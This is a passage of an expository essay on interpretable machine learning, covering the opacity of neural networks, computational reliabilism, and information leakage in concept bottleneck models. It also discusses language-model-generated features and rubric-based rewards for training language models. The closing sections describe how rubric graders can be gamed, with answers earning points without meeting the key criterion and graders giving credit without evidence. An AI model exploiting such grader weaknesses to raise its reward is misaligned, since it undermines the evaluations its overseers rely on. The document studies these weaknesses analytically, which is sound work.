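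Julian Newman has made a similar case for software in general. He argues that well-designed software is not opaque, because its modular structure helps people avoid, find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply that good engineering also creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the details of one level of a system so that people working on another level don't have to think about them.

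Both descriptions fit the lender. Because the system is divided into stages, the auditor can trace the refusal to the network, but no further. The auditor knows that 0.50 is wrong, but not why the network produced it or how many other applicants are affected by the same mistake.

This way of finding faults requires h to produce values that someone can check one at a time. Each stage must also be right on its own, and training the two together can prevent that. Suppose the network always returns values 0.10 too low, and training has compensated by raising the constant to 0.7. Then

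0.7 + 2(a − 0.1) − 3b = 0.5 + 2a − 3b

and every decision is what it should be, although every estimate of a is wrong. An auditor who tests the network alone will correctly report a fault. If the lender then fixes the network and leaves the constant at 0.7, everyone's log-odds rise by 0.2 and it starts approving people who should fall below the cutoff.

### Trusting a tested instrument

Few doctors could fully explain how an MRI scanner works, but Durán and Jongsma point out that they are still responsible for how they use one. People usually trust an instrument because somebody has tested it, whether or not they can see inside. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that being able to inspect every part of a model gives users no justification for accepting its decisions. If testing is what justifies trust, the claim that opacity only moves upstream could be true and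 matter much less than it seems to.

Durán and Formanek call their version of this idea computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a computed result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They developed the theory for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check, and they name four sources of evidence for reliability:

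- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the intended mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks at whether differently built models agree. One example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- The record of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source by itself.

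The lender could compare its network's estimates with payslips, train a second network of a different design, find out how similar networks have performed at other banks, and ask experienced loan officers whether the estimates look sensible.

The evidence must also be reliable. If a simulation of housing segregation starts from random positions and its random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable processes, but they admit they can't say where the chain ends. This resembles the relocation claim, because doubts about the network become doubts about the tests. The problem is less worrying in the lender's case, because a payslip is much easier to check than a network.

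Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that high accuracy is not enough either. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to separate criminals from non-criminals and obtained an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán objects that nothing connects such a pattern with criminality, a social concept that depends on laws and circumstances, not on the distance between someone's eyes. In addition to technical performance, he wants evidence that a model fits established knowledge and has survived scientific debate, which is close to asking for construct validity.

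Reliability can also depend on where a system is used. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. Grote describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

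Grote uses the Thai case against the philosopher Alex John London, who compares opaque models to drugs. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands if clinical trials show they work, and London would judge models the same way. Grote replies that a drug's measured effects often carry over to new settings, while a model's performance can change from one hospital to another in the same city. A lender that tested its network on salaried workers would likewise need to test it again before using it on freelancers.

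Computational reliabilism therefore requires testing h against the right quantity, on people like those the lender will assess, with a stated standard for passing. Grote finds the theory too vague about that standard. Under its formal definition, a reliable model only has to be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a bad predecessor could qualify.

Even a strict standard would apply to the network's overall performance. *From understanding to justifying* (2024), which applies the theory to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors and misclassifications if the algorithm is reliable as a whole. The nurse's case could be one of those errors. The theory also gives the lender little reason to want a transparent final layer, since the lender could test the whole system without ever publishing a formula. However, Durán and Jongsma accept transparency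 as one more indicator of reliability, and an intermediate value is something extra that testers can measure.

### Comparing the network with a loan officer

Without a network, the lender might ask a loan officer to read the bank statements and rate income stability from 0 to 1. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People can give reasons for their decisions, but often only afterwards, and those reasons may not match how they actually decided.

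Human judgements can even have misleading intermediate values. Lipton notes that when institutions attribute hiring and college admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality", those words often disguise racial or gender discrimination. People nevertheless demand more from algorithms, and Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

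In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the argument by Zerilli and colleagues as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if it is, nobody should ask it to be more transparent. Hill rejects the inference from equal transparency to equal treatment. He argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. They might therefore discriminate in new ways that people don't know to look for.

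Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard. According to Grote, they hold that malfunctions in technical systems come from poor design choices, so people need to be able to examine the technical details.

Hill's contrast seems too simple for lending. Two loan officers can disagree about the same bank statement, and a network that the lender has stopped training is in some ways more predictable than either, since an auditor can rerun it on an altered statement. But one officer's prejudice affects only that officer's cases, while a single network rates every applicant. If irregular pay dates lower its estimates, they do so for every nurse paid on such dates.

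The lender would need evidence about both loan officers and the network to use this comparison in the network's favour. It could have both rate the same applicants, check the ratings against payslips, and see whether either makes larger errors or concentrates them in one group. If the network did better, replacing it with a loan officer would make decisions worse without making them more transparent. But the nurse could show a loan officer her payslips and ask for a new rating, and the lender would have to provide a way to do the same with the network.

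## When intermediate values carry more than their names say

An estimate of income stability that matches the payslips can still leak other information about the applicant to the final layer. Researchers have studied this leakage mostly in concept bottleneck models, where they can train both stages and know the true value of every concept.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

Image researchers tried predicting from named concepts in 2009, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its modern form. One of the paper's models grades knee x-rays for arthritis. It estimates ten things radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses these estimates to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Another tells 200 species of birds apart using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black.

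An engineer can turn almost any neural network into such a model by resizing one layer so that it has one unit per concept. Each unit then learns to match values that people have recorded for the training images. In the notation f(x) = g(h(x)), h goes from the image to the concepts and g from the concepts to the output. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train them:

- In independent training, h learns to predict the recorded concepts, and g learns to predict the label from the recorded concepts. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
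- In sequential training, h learns first, in the same way. Then g learns from h's estimates, so it can adapt to their errors.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising label loss + λ × concept loss. The constant λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network.

| Training | X-ray grade, root-mean-square error | Birds misidentified |
| --- | --- | --- |
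| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not lower accuracy on the x-rays and lowered it by only a few points on the birds under joint training. When the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, the joint model misidentified 48.2% of them and the ordinary network 62.7%, because an ordinary network more easily learns to recognise a species by its usual background.

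The bird model's final layer is a weighted sum for each species, so a patient reader could follow it. The x-ray model ends in a small three-layer network, which is harder to follow.

Because g does not take the image as input, the model's decisions can depend only on the numbers in the concept layer. They are confined to the named concepts only if each number carries information about its concept and nothing else.

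### A leak of one hundredth

Suppose a lender trains a model with a single concept, "stable income". Every applicant in the data has a stable income, but half of them later default, so the true value of the concept is useless for predicting repayment. The network gives 0.91 to each person who will default and 0.92 to each person who will repay. The final layer is

log-odds of repayment = 1,000 × (s − 0.915)

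where s is the network's value. At 0.91 the log-odds are −5, a repayment probability of 0.007. At 0.92 they are +5, a probability of 0.993. The model predicts almost perfectly from a concept that is the same for everybody. An auditor who checks the concept will find no errors, since both values are above 0.5 and the right answer is always yes.

Rounding exposes the leak because both values become 1. The log-odds are then 85 for everyone, and the model now predicts that all the defaulters will repay. Retraining the final layer on the rounded values wouldn't help, because they are the same for both groups.

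Joint training strongly favors this solution. Both losses here are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Splitting the values into 0.91 and 0.92, instead of giving everyone 0.915, raises the average concept loss by 0.000015 and cuts the label loss from 0.693 to 0.007. The split therefore lowers the combined loss unless λ is above about 46,000.

A model has soft concepts if it passes probabilities to its final layer, and hard concepts if it first rounds them to yes or no. Models with soft concepts usually predict better, partly because the probabilities keep legitimate information about confidence (0.55 versus 0.99) and partly because they can leak information beyond the concepts they are named for.

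A reader of the formula would at least notice a weight of 1,000. With the weight of 2 in the running example, a difference of 0.01 in *a* moves the log-odds by only 0.02. But a leak can use the whole range from 0 to 1, as it does when a lender works backwards from an opaque score to set *a*, or it can spread over many concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't distinguish cats from dogs. If the network rates fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, the final layer can compare the two values and identify the animal, though neither value looks odd on its own.

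### The first leakage experiments

In 2021 Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the x-ray model by taking nearly all of its concepts away. They trained versions with one concept each and compared them with an "oracle", a final layer that receives the radiologists' recorded value. A single concept says only so much about severity, so no honest model should beat the oracle by much. These are the errors for one of the ten concepts and for all ten together:

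| Model | One concept (the tenth) | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. It had learned to encode the severity of the arthritis in a unit named after something else. The other nine concepts gave similar results, with errors from 0.45 to 0.50 for the joint model and from 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle.

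Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only kind that delivers the intended benefits of concept bottleneck models. But when they mapped which pixels influenced each bird concept, they found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even after independent training. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit these models, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison with the oracle.

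Sequential training can leak too, although it looks safe in that table because h is trained without the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two estimated probabilities. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

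A probability reflects how close an image comes to the network's boundary for "four". Digits of different shapes lie at different distances from that boundary, so the two probabilities also describe the digit's shape, though nobody trained them to. With independent training, the probabilities still contain this extra information, but g doesn't learn to use it because it learns from recorded yes-or-no values.

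Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. Each case had three independent hidden numbers, and the label was whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two only. Those signs determine the label when they agree, but the third number decides it when they differ, so the best possible AUC from the two true signs is 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two named units must also have carried information about the third sign. When the researchers added a spare, unnamed unit for the missing concept, it did not reliably learn that concept, and the named units still mixed concepts.

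*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) ran a version of the rounding test on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, but rounding them lowered it to about 0.5, as expected for unrelated concepts.

Rounding the intermediate values is a useful check for leaked information, but the resulting accuracy can mislead an auditor in two ways. Accuracy can fall because rounding removes legitimate uncertainty as well as leaked information. The same paper keeps some of that uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off, rounding each result and averaging the predictions. Accuracy can also stay high while information still leaks, because many yes-or-no values together can describe an image in detail, and ten of them allow 1,024 combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest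 number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they had expected.

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard concepts on the bird photographs. They counted a model's concepts as right only if it got all 112 right at once:

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
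| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

In the third row, the model almost never gets the full list right but still names the species four times in five. This doesn't prove a leak, because a model could miss three or four of the 112 attributes and still recognise the bird. The soft joint models provide better evidence, because they still made mistakes after the researchers supplied all the correct concepts. That should not have happened if the models had been using the concepts as named.

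The last row shows a remedy, an autoregressive model that predicts the concepts one after another and uses earlier predictions to make later ones. It can learn, for example, that an animal with scales has no fur. With this change, the model with hard concepts nearly matched the best soft model at predicting species and did far better at predicting the concepts.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Later work defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are unrelated, and one bit if A reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question B whose two answers were equally likely. In the "stable income" example, the true concept C is the same for everyone, so its mutual information with repayment Y is I(C; Y) = 0. The network's value Ĉ reveals repayment completely, so I(Ĉ; Y) is one bit and the model leaks one bit per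 applicant.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the two forms that researchers usually distinguish:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The network's value for a concept says more about the label than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The value for one concept says more about a different concept than the true concept does.

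Inter-concept leakage can make a final layer's weights misleading even when the predictions are good. In the test with three hidden numbers, the final layer overstated one concept's importance because that concept's unit also carried information about the others. If the lender's estimate of income stability partly reflected how much of the card limit people use, the weights of 2 and −3 would no longer separate the two effects. For this reason, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) considers leakage between concepts always undesirable, but accepts task leakage as useful when the concepts are insufficient, provided someone controls it.

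*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, where a model meets its training goal by a route its builders didn't intend. The shortcut is available when the concepts fail to capture everything in the input that helps predict the label. Havasi and colleagues propose a score for that condition:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This measure is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. It is 1 when the concepts contain all of that information, so other information would not help the model predict the label, and 0 when they contain none of it.

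These quantities have exact definitions, but researchers can only estimate them, because the network's values are continuous and sometimes consist of many numbers per concept. Researchers also need the concept's true value for each case. An auditor without payslips can't estimate how much more information about repayment the lender's a contains than real income stability does.

### Changing what the network learns

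*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept, but nothing in the objective penalises it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, one unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement, as long as it predicted the concept correctly.

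They add a penalty for the part of a unit's value that its concept doesn't explain. Under their assumptions, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the value and a fixed target, which is 3 for yes and −3 for no if the concept is yes-or-no. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit. In the "stable income" example, the penalty would pull everybody's value towards 3. A gap of 0.01 between the groups would add almost nothing to the squared penalty, but the noise would make it useless to the final layer. A gap large enough to be useful despite the noise would add more, and whether the model kept it would depend on the strength of the penalty.

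Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise all the information that the concept layer keeps about the image. They tried this on several types of concept model, and it improved the accuracy of all of them on the bird photographs. On object photographs, the better of two versions of the penalty raised a soft joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an unrestricted network. The results on animal photographs were mixed, and one hard model's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.3%.

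Galliamov and colleagues report less leakage and more dependable interventions, along with higher accuracy. Higher accuracy alone would not show that the concept layer is cleaner, because leakage also raises accuracy. Their penalty is blunter than the one Almudévar and colleagues use, because it limits all the information the layer takes from the image. That includes information about the concept itself, such as a bone spur, so a strong enough penalty will eventually blur the concept.

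Some newer models score concepts with a pretrained vision-language model instead of relying on people to record them. The vision-language model turns pictures and phrases into embeddings of d numbers each, and a concept's score is how closely the picture's embedding matches the phrase's. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, point out that as the number of phrases approaches d, even random phrases can give high accuracy. For example, if d = 2 and a picture's embedding is (u, v), one phrase might score it u + v and another u − v. Half the sum of the scores is u and half their difference is v, so a weighted sum of the two scores can reproduce any weighted sum of u and v, whatever the phrases mean. In practice, a model might recognise cats partly by their scores for "body paint" or "doors".

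Wang and Paschke address this by breaking the decision into steps. They group similar classes into a tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. If the first branch gives animals a probability of 0.9 over vehicles, and the next gives cats 0.8 over dogs, the probability of a cat is 0.72, apart from a calibration factor. The car concepts play no part in telling cats from dogs, and a reader can see which branching point determined the prediction. The trees matched the accuracy of flat models with the same number of concepts while using fewer of them for each prediction. This limits how many scores can carry extra information at each step, but a single score can still reflect things in the picture that aren't part of the named concept.

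### The case for tolerating some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles, however well it estimates fur and stripes. Recording concepts for every training case is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a later task will need. Finding concepts automatically doesn't solve this, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. On the bird data, models that restrict task leakage lose more accuracy than others when concepts are missing.

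Critics say that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that nobody can test this until someone defines "uninterpretable", and proposes judging models by three measurable things: the accuracy of the output, the accuracy of the concepts, and whether supplying correct concepts improves the output. Other critics worry that a leaking model relies on accidental patterns that will fail on new data. The reply is that this danger is real but common to all neural networks.

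One objection to leaking models is that a person can no longer reconstruct their reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leaks can't fully explain its predictions. This reply misses a difference that matters to an auditor. Incomplete hard concepts can't explain why one applicant repaid and another defaulted, but together with a readable final layer they do explain the model's output. In a leaking model, the terms in the final layer still add up to the output, but their names don't correctly describe the information they carry.

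The argument from incompleteness is stronger, and there is a way to accept it without hiding anything. A builder can give the leftover information its own place in the model, often called a side channel or residual. For the lender, the formula would become

log-odds of repayment = 0.5 + 2a − 3b + r

where r is whatever else the network has found. Take the applicant with a = 0.60 and b = 0.40, and suppose r is −0.2. The log-odds are 0.3 and the lender refuses. The applicant can see that her named values were good enough and that an unexplained term decided the case. If the network had instead reported her income stability as 0.50, the log-odds would also be 0.3, and she would wrongly learn that her income was too unstable. Predictive accuracy would be the same in both designs.

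Koh and colleagues worried that if a side channel already reflects part of a concept, correcting that concept no longer changes everything it should. Havasi and colleagues tested this by training models on some of the concepts and adding a side channel of 20 or 100 unnamed yes-or-no values. On hospital records, corrections worked as well as they did with the complete set of concepts. On bird data, they were less effective at first but soon caught up. The model can also make predictions without the side channel when a person needs a full explanation.

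### What an intervention tests

In an intervention, someone replaces an intermediate value with the correct one and recomputes the output. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct the bone spur value and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by using recorded concept values as the corrections. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

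The result concerns the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the actual swelling would not change the arthritis.

How well interventions work depends on how the model was trained. Independent models gained the most when the researchers corrected every concept, because their final layer had learned from correct values. Without corrections, they did slightly worse than the other models. For a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. The form of the final layer also mattered. Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer network at the end of the x-ray model with a weighted sum, which is easier to read, and corrections became less effective for reasons they could not explain.

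Correcting the bird models also required choosing which number to write in. The sequential and joint versions pass log-odds to the final layer, and the log-odds of a certain yes would be infinite. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's training values for yes and the 5th for no. Almudévar and colleagues object that if a unit carries information besides its concept, no particular number represents only "yes". Writing in the 95th percentile may change the other information as well. Their penalty gives each answer a definite number, which makes the correction well defined.

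A model can also pass this test and still have a leak. In the earlier example with values 0.91 and 0.92, suppose the final layer is a curve that gives log-odds of −5 at 0.91, +5 at 0.92 and 0 at exactly 1. If someone intervenes by entering the true value of 1 for every applicant, the model gives them all even odds, which is the best possible prediction from that concept. In daily use nobody enters a 1, so the model still uses the leaked information. An auditor would need to check how the final layer responds to the values the network actually produces, which is easy if the layer is a published curve.

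### Corrections that make the output worse

In the original version of that example, correcting a value clearly makes the prediction worse. The applicant at 0.91 does have a stable income, so a loan officer might reasonably change the value to 1. This raises the log-odds of repayment from −5 to 85, which makes repayment look certain for an applicant who will default.

A correction can also do harm without any leak, if two errors had been cancelling out. Suppose the lender estimates card use with a network too, and both estimates are too low for an applicant whose true values are a = 0.60 and b = 0.40:

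| Values used | a | b | Log-odds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both estimates | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.51 | approve |
| Only b corrected | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | refuse |
| Both corrected | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | approve |

If the applicant corrects *a* first, the lender approves her at every step. The order of corrections matters, but a test that covers only the beginning and the end would not detect a problem.

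One such case could be bad luck. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study corrections that raise the average loss over all cases. They call the harm partial if it appears after someone has corrected some of the concepts, and endpoint harm if it remains after all of them have been corrected. Partial corrections are normal, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and a busy doctor will check only a few.

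Their paper responds directly to Espinosa Zarlenga, who had argued that leakage is benign under two conditions. Sufficiency requires the side channel to contain everything useful in the input that the concepts leave out. Localisation requires the model's information about each named concept to stay in that concept's own unit. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to predict well once all its concepts are correct.

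Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions aren't enough. For any given increase in average loss, they can construct a model that satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as desired, but whose average loss rises by more than that amount after correction. The two conditions restrict where the information is, but not how the final layer responds to a change. During training, that layer receives only the combinations of concept and side-channel values that the network produces. Correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, which can create a combination that did not occur in training.

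The proof shows that such models exist, but not that they are common. A readable final layer also limits the damage. In the lender's formula, a lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 2, so correcting it can change the log-odds by at most 2, whatever r is. If the final layer were an unrestricted network, nobody could read such a limit from it.

To find out how common the harm is, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, the average loss was 0.0198 higher after all the corrections than before them. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the loss ended 0.0019 lower than it started, but in 91.2% of the orders it still rose above its starting value at least once along the way.

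That percentage sounds worse than it is, because any rise counts, however small, and each order has 49 intermediate points where one could occur. The largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054. Still, a person who stops after a few corrections cannot tell whether she has stopped at a bad point.

The proposed fix is an extra training penalty. At each training step, the computer picks a random set of concepts to correct, then corrects one more, and charges the model for any increase in loss:

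penalty = max(loss after the extra correction − loss before it, 0)

The penalty can change the final layer and the side channel but not the concept estimates, so training can't reduce it by distorting the concepts. Combined with the earlier method, the penalty cut the average largest rise to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Species accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 77.9% for the models without special training, but the concept estimates were slightly less accurate than in those models.

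In both the bird data and the artificial data, leakage did more harm when the concepts left out more of what the task needed. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's view that incompleteness is the underlying problem, but it also means that leakage is least safe when the concepts leave out the most, which is when builders have the most reason to allow it.

Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that real users won't correct concepts in random order. At a lender, refused applicants have a reason to look for errors, but approved applicants don't. If the network overestimates a as often as it underestimates it, the lender will hear mainly about the underestimates. Each correction would be right, but the estimates as a whole would drift upwards, so the lender would also need to check a random sample of approved applicants.

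## Language models as the source of the estimates

A lender can now estimate something like income stability by giving a language model the applicant's bank statements and asking for a number, instead of training its own network. Builders usually ask the model the same set of questions about each text or record. The answers form a table with one row per case and one column per question, and a logistic regression, decision tree or weighted checklist combines the columns. In the notation f(x) = g(h(x)), the language model is h, its answers are the intermediate values, and the regression, tree or checklist is g.

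The questions are in ordinary English, so anyone can read them. The model that answers them is a very large network, and another company often runs it.

### Ten questions about a credit file

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, also leave the choice of questions to a language model. Their system works in a loop:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, receives the task and some labelled examples, and writes ten yes-or-no questions.
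2. The same model answers all ten for every training case.
3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each answer.
4. The program works out which cases the regression got wrong and how much accuracy falls without each question.
5. The model receives these results and writes a new set, keeping the most useful questions. The program adopts the new set only if it predicts better on training cases left out of the fitting.

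The researchers ran 15 rounds on each of three tasks. One of them uses FICO's home-equity data, which Chen and colleagues had modelled with ten readable sub-scores. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | News topic (4 classes) | Emotion (7 classes) | Credit risk (2 classes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression on word frequencies | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| First set of questions | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
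| Evolved questions | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| Language model asked directly | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

Each task had only 500 cases, with a fifth of them kept for testing, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The difference on the credit task is too large to be chance. When the model had to classify applicants directly, it did about as well as random guessing. On a test set with equal numbers in each class, it marked 81% of applicants as at risk, including at least 80% of those who were at risk and at least 74% of those who weren't.

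Finding this failure took only a count of the model's answers in each class, which an auditor can do with any black box. Butler and colleagues present it as a failure that overall accuracy hides and readable features expose, but the readable features are more useful for checking a single decision.

The question with the most weight is whether the applicant's revolving debt is above 40% of the limit, a question similar to b in the running example. Its weight is 0.652, so a yes multiplies the odds of being in the at-risk class by about 1.9. If the true figure is 38% and the model wrongly answers yes, the odds nearly double. A loan officer can catch this error by checking the credit report.

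A line of code could also make that comparison, without ever misreading the number. The lender could use the language model to find good thresholds, then stop using it and keep an ordinary scorecard. The most informative baseline for the credit task would therefore have been a scorecard fitted to the original columns, which the paper doesn't include.

The instructions to the model ruled out questions that need subjective judgement. If a lender asked whether an applicant's letter "seems reliable", an auditor would have no record to check the answer against. Even with complete access to the model, the auditor could only collect other people's opinions. Model graders also do worse on questions like this. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed with human experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether research plans addressed the stated requirements, but only 50% to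 66% of the time on clear execution. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) suggests that grading criteria work better when the grader can compare the answer with an external reference.

### Rubrics that grade and train other models

AI developers use the same design to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. The reward often comes from a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences that outputs a score without an explanation.

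At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added a readable sum to that number. They broke a safety policy into short statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is the weight on a φ. The first term is still opaque, like the r that a side channel adds to the lender's formula. The graders' accuracy on single statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. The researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 hand-labelled responses they had used to tune the grading instructions, so 94% is probably a little too high.

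*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) describes a second design, with less readable weights. It scores each answer on 19 named qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and a small network chooses the weights for each prompt. A reader can see how the weighted scores add up for one prompt but can't tell why, for example, safety counted for more than helpfulness. Most of the 19 scores were also highly correlated with verbosity, so a wordy answer could score higher on qualities unrelated to length. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, just large enough to remove the correlation on a reference dataset.

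*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own checklist. A model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The paper also tests giving a model the whole checklist and asking for one overall number, which removes the readable final layer. That number may depend only weakly on the checklist. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which a model's scores on individual criteria explained 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

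Adding up the points openly at least lets people find bad weights. Suppose a medical checklist gives five points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and one point for each of five style criteria. An answer that never mentions an ambulance can still earn half the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

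Wrong marks are harder to find than bad weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for them directly by deleting the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the grader still gives credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces the problem by letting ordinary code check criteria such as a date or an option letter. The choice of grader also affects the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different graders, and its test scores varied substantially.

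### How often a single answer is right

The best-known check of a model grader comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The check uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated it on 3,000 graded responses and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, almost the same as the original 0.709. Newer models have not clearly done better. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a panel of five that included Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.681, though on a different sample and against the physicians' majority view. Disagreement among physicians also limits how high any grader can score.

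*BLUEX v2* (2026) compares a model with two human graders on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. The two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of criteria, while the model agreed with one of them on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%. The model's most common mistake was to give credit where the people gave none.

Finer scales make agreement worse. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when graders chose between met and not met, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had three inexpensive models rate essays by English learners. The models matched the human label 14% to 30% of the time, whereas individual human raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time.

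A model's total score can be much more reliable than the individual scores that make it up. In *iRULER* (2026), a model's agreement with two writing tutors was 0.88 for the total score but only 0.53 to 0.73 for single criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the individual scores are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. A reliable total is enough for ranking essays, but a lender that tells an applicant which question counted against her needs the answer to that question to be right.

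### Changes of model version

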